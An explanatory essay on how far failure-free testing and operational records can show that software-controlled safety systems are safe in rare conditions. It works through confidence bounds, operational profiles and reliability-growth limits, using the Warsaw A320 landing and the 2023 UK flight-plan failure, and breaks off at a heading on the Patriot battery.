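# Whether reliability evidence shows that software-controlled systems are safe in rare conditions

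## Reliability, safety and the claim to be judged

Software shuts down nuclear reactors, moves the control surfaces of airliners, sets the dose in radiotherapy machines and steers some cars. Before such a system goes into service, someone, perhaps a regulator, an independent assessor or an engineer at the manufacturer, has to decide whether it is safe enough. Much of the evidence will be a record of nothing going wrong, such as ten thousand passed tests or five years of use without an incident. This record is useful, but it is hard to tell how much it shows about safety, because a system can run for years without failing and then fail in a situation that neither its testers nor its users had produced.

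*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) applies the practice of fields such as aircraft flight control to AI. It gives the assessor four questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality affects its development, and how much anyone should trust it. A clean record helps answer the last question, but only after someone has answered the first two.

### The basic terms

A *fault* is a defect in the design or code, and a *failure* is the wrong behaviour that results when an input triggers the fault. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a car whose air bags went off if the driver pressed the brake pedal while the radio was on and a rear window was moving. Simulation tools exposed the fault, an unintended path through the car's electronics, in time to prevent a failure in which an air bag inflated in traffic. Each of the driver's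 actions is ordinary, but a test engineer would have had little reason to try them together.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm when combined with certain outside conditions. A reactor at full power with its cooling pumps stopped is in a hazardous state even if no one is hurt.

Some protective functions act only when something else has gone wrong. A *demand* is an occasion when such a function has to act, such as when coolant temperature passes the limit at which the reactor should shut down. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the function fails on one demand drawn from its actual use. A shutdown system with a pfd of 0.001 fails on average once in a thousand demands. For functions that run all the time, the usual measure is the *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour or per mile. An engine controller that averages two failures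 per million hours has a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in actual use. For an airliner's braking system, it would give the share of landings on dry runways, on wet runways, in crosswinds and so on. A *rare condition* is a situation whose share is so small that it seldom or never arises in ordinary testing and use.

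A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to a notice from AmSECT, an American society for people who run heart-lung machines, operators of nuclear plants, public transport and defence equipment must produce safety cases in the United Kingdom, Norway, Australia and New Zealand. A *learned component* is one whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out, such as a neural network trained on labelled pictures to pick out pedestrians in camera images.

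### Why fixed faults produce failures at irregular times

*Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) describes software as "pure design" because it does not wear out and every failure results from a human mistake. In an unmodified program, that mistake has been present from the start. If a program fails on a given input, it will fail whenever that input recurs with the same internal state and timing, until someone removes the fault. Engineers therefore call these failures systematic, as opposed to random hardware failures, and newcomers often conclude that probability does not apply to software failures.

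Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, answers that the word "systematic" conflates the mechanism by which a fault causes a failure with the failure process that users observe. The mechanism is deterministic, but the observed process is not, because nobody knows which inputs trigger the fault or when one will next occur. If people knew the inputs, they would repair the fault.

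A formula makes the division plain. Let *p(x)* be the probability that the next demand is of kind *x*, and let *f(x)* be 1 if the software fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. Then

pfd = Σ *p(x)* · *f(x)*, summed over all kinds of demand.

All the chance comes from *p*, since *f* is deterministic. Suppose the code of a shutdown system mishandles only one kind of demand, in which two sensors cross their limits within the same few milliseconds. At a plant where one demand in 10,000 takes that form, the pfd is 0.0001. At a plant where one demand in 100 does, the same code has a pfd of 0.01. The figure therefore applies to the product in a particular environment, which is why Littlewood calls it loose talk to speak of the reliability of a software product.

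Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood reproduces data that Adams published in 1984 on nine large IBM products. In each product, roughly a third of the faults fell in the rarest class, where each fault causes a failure about once in 60,000 months of running, or 5,000 years. A program with a hundred such faults and no others would fail about once in fifty years. It could easily run for a decade without failing, but that would not show that the code was free of faults.

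### Meeting the specification and causing harm

*Reliability* is the probability that a system meets its specification for a stated time and in stated conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, whether or not the system meets its specification. A system can therefore have either property without the other.

A radiotherapy machine that cuts its beam whenever two dose sensors disagree slightly could interrupt treatment several times a week. That is poor reliability, but the interruptions delay patients without harming them. The National Research Council makes the general point that a system can be dependable in the properties that matter even if some of its functions fail repeatedly. Shutting down when a fault is detected keeps people safe only if stopping is itself safe, which is not the case for a flight-control computer at 10,000 metres.

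In the opposite case, a system meets its specification and contributes to deaths. This happened at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in a thunderstorm. The Polish investigators' report, which Peter Ladkin annotates in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, describes the landing almost second by second. An earlier crew had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind that can take away lift close to the ground, so the pilots followed their flight manual and approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They had a strong tailwind and banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind they expected. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway, and the left main wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

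According to Ladkin's synopsis in *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, the pilots had no spoilers or reverse thrust for nine seconds, and the wheel brakes took effect only after thirteen. The spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce its lift after landing, would extend only if both main landing-gear legs carried at least 6,300 kilograms each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust would work only with weight on both legs. Designers impose such conditions because spoilers or reverse thrust in the air can bring an aircraft down. At Warsaw the extra speed kept the wings generating lift, which left too little weight on the left leg. Neither spoiler condition held, so the logic classed the aircraft as airborne, and the crew could not override it. When the left wheels took the load, 1,275 metres of flooded runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots,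 hit an embankment 90 metres further on and burned. A passenger and the training captain in the right-hand seat died.

The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, but they also found several problems outside the braking logic. The crew did not act on the tailwind shown on their displays, three of the four main tyres were considerably worn, and the aircraft needed more than the length of the runway to stop at that speed on standing water. It would therefore be wrong to say that the software caused the accident. But the braking logic, working exactly as specified, delayed braking by nine seconds when the crew had no time to spare.

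That airframe had completed 6,721 flights, a respectable number, but this record provides very little evidence about fast, banked touchdowns on standing water with a tailwind. More testing of the usual kind would not have helped much either, because an engineer who checked the braking logic against its specification would have judged its behaviour at Warsaw to be correct.

### Leveson's argument, and the case for numbers

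Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on system safety for decades, regards this pattern as normal. In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson and Thomas (2023) argue that in many and perhaps most software-related accidents, the software did what its designers had specified, and the requirements were at fault. The usual methods of assessing safety date from electromechanical machines. They assign each component a probability of failure, assume that components fail more or less independently, and combine the figures into a risk for the whole system. Leveson and Thomas argue that software undermines every part of this approach. A wrong requirement is not a component failure and has no known probability. Software also connects components that used to be separate, so their failures can no longer be assumed to be independent. Human operators now supervise computers instead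 of reading gauges, and nobody can estimate an error rate for that task.

If that is right, safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, so perfecting one component is not enough. Leveson and Thomas want engineers to design safety in from the start and certification to drop the probabilistic methods they consider no longer feasible. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the argument to learned components: no choice of model or algorithm alone can make an AI system safe, because the hazards depend on where people use it, whom it affects and which institutions surround it.

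The best answer was published thirty years before that column. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) start from the premise that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements where other risks are treated numerically. They reason that whoever decides whether a plant may operate has to add up the contributions to risk from pumps, valves, operators and computers, and cannot reach a total without the computer's contribution. Approving the plant anyway amounts to accepting some figure for the computer without stating it. Most of the paper shows that, for the most demanding targets, no known method can confirm that figure.

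The two sides are partly talking about different numbers. Leveson's objection seems decisive against a number that counts only departures from specification, because the braking logic at Warsaw would add nothing to that count. It has much less force against a number that counts occurrences of a hazard, whatever their cause. "Aircraft on the runway, braking commanded, no braking for more than two seconds" has some frequency per landing, and Warsaw is an instance of it. The objection still applies to the evidence for such a frequency. To estimate it, an assessor needs data from situations as they arise in the world, including those that nobody thought to write into the requirements, and nobody has enough of that data to estimate very small frequencies. This is a strong reason to distrust small numbers, but it does not show that a decision-maker can do without them.

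The dispute is partly over how to define safety. Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, defines it as freedom from accidents, which leaves no obvious place for a tolerable frequency of accidents. Risk assessors define it as freedom from unacceptable risk, and must then say how much risk is acceptable. The argument has continued. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a standard that gives no guidance on certain reliability predictions because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". City, University of London's *Bev Littlewood* lists a 2022 critical response by Littlewood and Strigini to a paper by Daniels and Tudor.

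There is more agreement about what a safety argument should look like. Leveson (2020), in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, criticized the idea of building the software architecture first and generating the requirements later, and attributed it to the National Research Council's report. The report's editors, Jackson, Millett and Thomas, replied in a letter that it recommends the reverse. They wrote that safety needs a compelling, reasoned argument and that engineers should shape the design with that argument in mind. Leveson reread the report and withdrew the criticism. On either view, somebody has to write down early what the argument is supposed to establish.

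### Writing a claim that evidence can refute

The claim "the system is safe" is too vague for any test result to contradict. The National Research Council asks for claims that state the properties the system will show, the assumptions about its environment, and the level of dependability, preferably as a number. For a particular system, this means specifying the hazard, its maximum frequency, the conditions, the system version, and the level of confidence.

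Each of them is necessary. Without the hazard, harmless and dangerous failures are counted together. A false alarm and an alarm that stays silent in a fire are both failures, but they contribute quite differently to risk. Without the conditions, *p(x)* in the formula above has no values. The version matters because a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removed. Without a stated confidence, the reader cannot tell whether a bound rests on a hundred tests or a hundred thousand.

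For a reactor shutdown function the claim might read as follows, with a release number and a confidence level chosen for illustration:

> When a plant variable crosses its trip limit while the reactor is at power, release 3.1 of the protection software, running on the installed hardware, fails to start a shutdown on at most one demand in 10,000, for the mix of demands expected at this plant. The confidence in this claim is 99 per cent.

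A failure to shut down when needed counts against this claim, even if the software followed its specification exactly, but an unnecessary shutdown does not.

The required pfd has to come from an analysis of the plant. Suppose the plant's designers can tolerate a demand without a shutdown once in 10,000 years, and they expect one demand a year. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the demand rate gives a pfd of 10⁻⁴. If demands come ten times a year, the same tolerance requires 10⁻⁵, so software with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ is no longer good enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which an assessor may never assume a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. According to Littlewood, the requirement for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was 10⁻³, ten times looser than that limit.

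A flight-control function works continuously, so its claim takes the form of a rate:

> In passenger service, within the approved limits of speed, weight and weather, release 3.1 of the flight-control software prevents continued safe flight and landing less than once in a billion flight hours on average. The confidence in this claim is 99 per cent.

The requirement for civil airliners is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure on any aircraft of a given type, from the first one's entry into service to the last one's retirement. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers usually translate this into a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is an average of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

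Their 1993 paper shows why the translation is sensible, with a calculation they credit to Miller. Take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. The result they give implies about 3,300 flight hours per aircraft per year, or nine hours a day:

1,000 × 30 × 3,300 ≈ 10⁸ flight hours

10⁸ hours × 10⁻⁹ per hour = 0.1 expected catastrophic failures

Even if a system exactly meets the target, the probability that it causes at least one catastrophe during the life of the fleet is 1 − e^(−0.1), or a little under 0.1. Each aircraft also has many critical systems. With ten of them, each exactly on target and failing independently, the probability of at least one catastrophe rises to about 63 per cent. If the target were loosened to 10⁻⁷, a single system that just met it would be expected to cause ten catastrophes. The requirement is strict because fleets are large and fly for decades, so it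 remains reasonable even though nobody can test a system for a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a failure rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, because safety-related failures of flight-control equipment are most likely at take-off and landing. The 10⁸ hours in the calculation could be a hundred million one-hour flights or ten million ten-hour flights. A hazard like the one at Warsaw, which can arise only in the seconds after touchdown, would have ten times as many opportunities to occur in the one-hour flights.

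## How much failure-free testing supports a claim

The shutdown and flight-control claims both put an upper limit on how often a dangerous failure occurs. The simplest evidence for either is a long run of tests without a failure, and elementary probability gives the required length.

### The failure-free bound

Suppose that the shutdown software has a pfd of *p*, and that testers give it *n* demands, each drawn independently from the mix expected at the plant. The software handles any one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run is very unlikely. After a clean run, the assessor can therefore work out the value of *p* at which the result would have been too improbable to believe. For a confidence *C*, that value satisfies

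(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

and is the *confidence bound*, the highest pfd still compatible with the evidence at that confidence. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p* when *p* is small.

The numerator is 3.00 at 95 per cent confidence and 4.61 at 99 per cent. For the shutdown function, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands at 99 per cent confidence, the exact formula gives 46,050 failure-free demands. A plant with one demand a year would take 46,050 years to reach that number, while a simulator running one a minute would take 32 days.

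For a function that runs continuously, the chance of no failure in *t* hours at a failure rate λ is e^(−λ*t*), so supporting a claim about that rate with confidence *C* takes −ln(1 − *C*)/λ failure-free hours. The flight-control target of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore needs about 3 billion failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence, and 4.6 billion at the 99 per cent that the claim specifies. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier would take about 900 years to fly 3 billion hours, which is thirty times its service life. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that an annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, gives the same figure of 3 billion hours for its strictest class of continuous function.

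That paper also challenges these formulas' assumption that the probability of failure stays the same from one run to the next. It describes a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and produces a wrong output when the counter wraps round to zero. After 65,535 correct runs, the formula gives a pfd below 0.00007 with 99 per cent confidence, but the next run fails. How serious this limitation is depends on how much data the software keeps between runs, and the paper accepts that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that stores nothing. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) calls independence an idealisation, but a sensible one for reactor protection, because demands are far apart and a restart after each shutdown may clear the system's memory. Independence is harder to defend for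 software that runs for weeks without a restart.

### What a clean record predicts

The confidence level in these formulas describes how reliably the test rejects software that isn't good enough. If the true pfd is exactly at the limit, the software has a 1 per cent chance of passing a test at 99 per cent confidence. An operator is more likely to want to know the probability that the system will get through the next year without failing, which the confidence level doesn't give.

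Littlewood and Strigini answer that question with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer states a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and then revises it in the light of the results. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they treat every failure rate as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the revised density for the rate λ is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−λ*t*), over that density gives

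P(no failure in a further *t* hours) = ∫ e^(−λ*t*) · *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of lasting as long again. Flight-control software that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has a 99.9 per cent chance of completing the next ten-hour flight without failure, but only about one chance in 10,000 of completing the 10⁸ hours that the fleet will fly. The 10⁻⁹ target implies roughly a 90 per cent chance of completing those fleet hours without failure. To expect that, the observer would need to have seen 900 million failure-free hours.

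Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is rather unrealistic, since most assessors know something about how a system was built. But with a more favourable prior, nearly all the final confidence has to come from the prior itself. In one of their examples, an observer wants a 50 per cent chance that a system will last a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. To reach 50 per cent after a failure-free test, the observer must start at 46 per cent.

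### When a test ends in a failure

If one failure occurs and the software stays as it is, the assessor has to consider how probable it was to see no more than one. With *m* standing for the target rate multiplied by the test time, the condition becomes

e^(−*m*) · (1 + *m*) = 1 − *C*

At 95 per cent confidence *m* rises from 3.00 to 4.74, so the flight-control function needs 4.74 billion hours in total. The same method extends to further failures:

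| Failures seen | Test length at 95 per cent | Test length at 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ target | 4.61 ÷ target |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ target | 6.64 ÷ target |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ target | 8.41 ÷ target |

For the shutdown function at 99 per cent, one failure raises the total from 46,050 demands to about 66,400.

In practice a regulator will not license protection software with a known fault, so the engineers repair the fault, and the question is what test the repaired version must then pass. Littlewood and Wright faced this question when a utility offered to run 5,000 simulated demands on a reactor's protection software to support a pfd of 0.001. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as a new product and repeat the same test. This ignores the demands handled correctly before the failure, which makes it look strict, but it also ignores the failure itself, which may be a sign of poor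 workmanship or an unusually difficult problem. A developer who may repeat the test indefinitely will also pass eventually, even if the repairs achieve nothing. With a pfd of exactly 0.001, about one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

Littlewood and Wright take any failure during testing into account when they calculate how much more testing the repaired software needs. If every probability of failure on demand is considered equally likely at the outset, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. If it fails on the first demand, the repaired version must handle another 6,634 without failure. That number falls to 5,635 if the failure comes on the 1,000th demand, and to 2,033, less than half the original test, if it comes on the last.

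They regard that leniency as a defect and attribute it to stating the requirement as a limit on the pfd. Even after 4,602 clean demands, their model gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next thousand. If the regulator instead requires a given probability of surviving a stated number of future demands, a failed test always makes the next test longer. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 46 demands, the first test is again 4,602 demands long, but a failure on the last one now leads to a second test of 4,627.

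None of these rules allows for a repair that makes the software worse, and there is no limit to how much worse a repair can make it. Littlewood points out that the history before the last failure contains no information about the latest repair, so the only good evidence is a long failure-free run afterwards. This is why ten thousand failure-free hours are better evidence than ten thousand hours with ten failures whose faults have all been repaired. Neither program has a known fault, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that anyone who runs the second for another ten thousand hours should expect to find more faults.

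### Butler and Finelli's test times

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied these formulas to aircraft. They assumed a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the hourly target above. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for its first failure. Running ten copies in parallel would reduce the expected wait to 114,155 years, a hundred copies to 11,415, and ten thousand to 114. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

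A single failure is also weak evidence. Testers would have to wait for three failures to distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that is ten times worse, with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1 per cent risk of accepting the bad one. With ten thousand copies under test, that would take 342 years.

Butler and Finelli then convert hours into inputs, because control software runs in a repeating cycle and can fail in any cycle. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission contains 360,000 inputs. Dividing 10⁻⁹ by 360,000 gives a permitted failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

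The conversion also reveals an exception. If each test takes *R* seconds and a mission contains *N* inputs, the expected time to the first failure is *R* × *N* / 10⁻⁹ seconds. A system that receives few inputs needs far fewer tests, and if testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, the totals fall quickly:

| Inputs in operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
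| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli consider these figures optimistic. Testers cannot change the input rate, which is a property of the system. Slower systems usually do more computing per input, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Butler and Finelli set the exception aside because such systems do not usually count as real-time software. But a reactor shutdown function is very close to this exception, which is why testing it on 46,050 demands is practical and testing for 3 billion flight hours is not.

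### Extrapolating from repairs

A project that cannot run a long failure-free test will usually have a long record of failures and repairs from its development. Analysts can use this record with *reliability growth models*, statistical models that fit a trend to the times between successive failures and extrapolate it to estimate the current version's reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the method often gives accurate predictions for modest reliability targets, provided that the test inputs resemble actual use. Analysts can also compare several models' past predictions with what happened next to learn which models to trust.

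Progress gets slower as the target rises. Littlewood and Strigini show this with failure data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

From the first row to the last, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini report the same law of diminishing returns throughout their work.

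Adams's data on IBM products show why early repairs bring large gains and later ones bring little. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In the first of the nine products, 0.7 per cent of the faults each caused a failure about once in 19 months of running. Multiplying each class's share of the faults by its failure rate shows that these few faults cause more than 40 per cent of all failures, while the 5,000-year faults described earlier cause less than 1 per cent. Repairing the 2 per cent of faults that cause failures most often removes about two-thirds of the failures. Each remaining fault causes a failure about once in 16 years of running, or less often, so repairing it hardly changes the failure rate.

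Butler and Finelli tested whether a growth model could nevertheless reach the aviation target. They used an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which the failure probability per input of a program called A1 fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded stages of repair. Each repair removed about three-quarters of the remaining failure probability, so the results lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to get the probability below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The 23rd bug would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second the expected time to find it would be 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the expected time to find the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

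The calculation favours the model by assuming that a line fitted to six points holds across another eleven orders of magnitude and that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that reliability in some large systems eventually levels off, when a repair is as likely to do harm as good. They think a better growth model would not solve the problem, because there is too little evidence.

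### Where enough testing is possible

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers give up on numbers too readily. Ashmore considers a system that fails if a software component and a mechanical component both fail, or if a third component fails alone. The mechanical component fails with probability 10⁻² and the third with probability 10⁻⁵. Analysts commonly enter an absurdly small figure for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third component appear to be the main source of risk. If the software's true figure is 10⁻², the software and mechanical components both fail with probability 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, and engineers should address that risk first. An estimate of the software's figure correct to within a factor of ten would have been enough to show this.

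Ashmore's team also built an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service, and it ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core. A claim of 10⁻⁶ at 99 per cent confidence needs 4.61 million tests, which a 32-core machine would complete at that speed in under eight minutes. If the software takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, there are 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine could try them all in about four hours. Exhaustive testing needs no statistical inference, provided that the output depends only on the current inputs. Ashmore suggests that where a complete test is impractical, engineers may still be able to try every input on which a monitoring program has to order a shutdown.

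For real-time software, however, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, which he describes as "stretching the bounds of plausibility". The tests also need hardware that behaves like the hardware in service, a realistic distribution of inputs, and an *oracle*, which automatically decides whether each output is correct. In his own environment, the software alone could run about a million cases a second, but the oracle took most of the running time.

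Ashmore's results are compatible with the earlier papers, which readers often overstate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that even sympathetic readers think their 1993 article set a fixed limit, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. It set no such limit, and they call it absurd to apply one to every system, since a protection system may consist of a few lines of code while air traffic control runs on vast networks of programs. The reliability an assessor can establish depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required.

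They agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they expect doubts to remain about the test equipment and the oracle. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the oracle would accept the failure that matters, perhaps because its developers misread the same requirement as the programmers. If the oracle does have this flaw, a run without reported failures provides no evidence about that failure, however many tests it includes. To reach 99 per cent confidence, the assessor needs other evidence, such as an independent check of the oracle.

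## Whether the tests cover the conditions of use

The 46,050 failure-free demands support the shutdown claim only for the mix of demands that the testers used. The claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 10,000 is an average over that mix, so a system that works well in common situations can meet it while failing very often in a rare one.

### The average and its parts

Suppose an assessor sorts all possible demands into conditions, such as a slow leak, a sudden pipe break or a loss of electrical power. Let *P(c)* be the probability that the next demand arises in condition *c*, and let *q(c)* be the probability that the software fails on a demand in that condition. Then

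pfd = Σ *P(c)* · *q(c)*, summed over all conditions.

This is the earlier formula with the kinds of demand grouped into conditions. A condition usually contains many kinds of demand, and the software may fail on only some of them, so *q(c)* can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that one condition arises in one demand in a million, and that the software always fails in it and never fails otherwise. The pfd is 10⁻⁶ × 1, or one in a million, so the claim of one in 10,000 is true with a factor of a hundred to spare. The probability that 46,050 randomly drawn demands never include the condition is

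(1 − 10⁻⁶)^46,050 ≈ e^(−0.046) ≈ 0.955

The tests therefore have a 95.5 per cent chance of missing the condition. If they do, the software passes, the assessor correctly accepts the claim, and the software fails to shut down the first plant that meets the condition. To have a 95 per cent chance of testing the condition at least once, the testers would need about 3 million demands, which would take 5.7 years on a simulator running one a minute.

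The formula also shows what the claim implies about each condition. No single term can exceed the total, so *q(c)* is at most the claimed pfd divided by *P(c)*:

| How often the condition arises | Expected number in 46,050 tests | Chance that the tests miss it | Highest *q(c)* if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 100 | 460 | negligible | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46 | negligible | 10 per cent |
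| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 1 per cent | no limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.46 | 63 per cent | no limit |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.046 | 95.5 per cent | no limit |

For any condition that arises in one demand in 10,000 or fewer, the claim is compatible with software that fails every time.

A few successful encounters with a rare condition do not change this much. Suppose the tests happen to include it five times and the software handles all five correctly. The failure-free formula applies within the condition, with *n* equal to 5:

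(1 − *q*)⁵ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 0.45

If software passes five tests in a rare condition without failing, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails there less than about 45 per cent of the time. Lowering that figure to 1 per cent takes 299 tests in that condition without a failure. If the condition occurs once in a million demands, random testing would need about 299 million demands to include it that often, so testers have to sample it deliberately.

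### When the average is a poor guide

The average is the right figure for a target like the shutdown function's, which limits how often the function fails to respond to a demand. It is less useful when some failures do far more harm than others, because it counts all failures equally. Suppose the software fails on one in 20,000 ordinary demands, when operators have time to shut the reactor down by hand. Suppose it also fails on every demand in the one-in-a-million condition, when they do not have time. The ordinary failures then account for 98 per cent of the pfd but almost none of the harm.

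The average also does not show whether failures happen together. If 1,000 units each face one demand a day and the one-in-a-million condition affects them separately, one unit fails about every 2.7 years. If the condition affects them all at once, as a date that the software mishandles would, all 1,000 fail together about once every 2,700 years. The pfd is one in a million in both cases. In the second case, the chance that all the units fail together during a service life of 30 years is about 1 per cent, which may be unacceptable if they are, for example, the braking systems of a country's trains.

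Both examples assume that the assessor knows the operational profile. If the one-in-a-million condition becomes a thousand times more frequent after deployment, the pfd rises to 10⁻³, ten times the claimed limit. A wrong guess about the profile before deployment has the same effect. Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, reports that reliability experts answered wrongly when asked whether the confidence figures apply to every distribution of inputs. The formulas hold for any profile, as long as the tests and the demands in service both follow it.

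An assessor who doubts the profile can still derive a weaker bound. If no condition is more than ten times as frequent in service as it was in the tests, each term of the sum grows by at most a factor of ten, so a bound of 10⁻⁴ becomes 10⁻³. This method fails for a condition that the testers left out, because its test frequency is zero and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. More tests of the same kind will not include that condition either. They also will not help if the test cannot show the failure, either because the oracle accepts the wrong output or because each run ends before the failure develops.

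### The UK air traffic failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace. The software, FPRSA-R, takes each plan, extracts the part of the route that lies in UK airspace and passes it on for display to controllers. NATS, the company that runs en-route air traffic control over the UK, says in its final investigation report that the system had processed over 15 million plans since September 2018 without causing a delay.

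The flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris, was valid. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints as usual, so the message contained the airline's original route and a longer list. From the longer list, the program identified the waypoint APSOV as the entry to UK airspace and SITET as the exit. It then searched the original route for both and found only APSOV. Airlines don't have to list an exit point, so the program searched for the next waypoint on the longer list, ETRAT, which was also missing, and then for DVL, the code for Deauville in France.

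The original route contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville. The program now had an exit point from UK airspace that came before the entry point. It could not extract a route between them, so it shut itself down to avoid sending controllers false data. A backup running the same software on separate hardware took over, received the same plan and shut itself down too. The sequence took less than 20 seconds.

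Staff then entered plans by hand. The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), set up an independent panel to examine the failure. The panel's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) puts the manual rate at about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800. Automatic processing resumed after almost six hours. NATS's preliminary report (2023) estimated that airlines had cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. According to the panel, the failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. NATS found no safety incident resulting from the failure, so this was a failure of reliability, and the shutdown and traffic limits preserved safety.

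One failure in 15 million plans is a low rate, about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per plan, but it counts only one failed plan, even though the failure stopped the processing of all the others. The condition also stopped being rare once it had occurred, because the message system kept the plan in its queue and sent it again whenever engineers reconnected the software. Every restart therefore ended in the same failure.

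Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and seldom because an identifiable stress is too high. NATS lists six attributes that a plan needed to cause this failure, including a waypoint name that appeared once on each side of UK airspace and an exit point missing from the original route. Suppose, for illustration, that each attribute occurs independently in one plan in 16. All six would then occur together in about one plan in 17 million. A test set of 400,000 plans would contain each attribute about 25,000 times and each pair about 1,600 times, but would have only a 2 per cent chance of containing all six together. NATS reports that the combination never arose in over 400,000 test plans, although some contained other variations of duplicate waypoints.

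In July 2024, NATS added to its report that its engineers had run the original 2018 software on the same plan, and it did not shut down. A separate check detected that the route was impossible and set the plan aside for manual processing. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, rewrote that part of the program in 2021, and the new version lacked the check. The rewrite left *P(c)* unchanged but raised *q(c)* from 0 to 1.

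NATS nevertheless kept its figure of one failure in about 15 million plans because, it said, the earlier versions had never received such a plan. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often such plans arrive, but it is not the failure rate of the software that failed, which had processed only the plans filed since the rewrite. The preliminary report had also described it as certain that nobody had filed such a plan before, because the primary and backup systems had never both stopped. That reasoning works only for software that stops when it receives such a plan, and the 2018 version would not have stopped.

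### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

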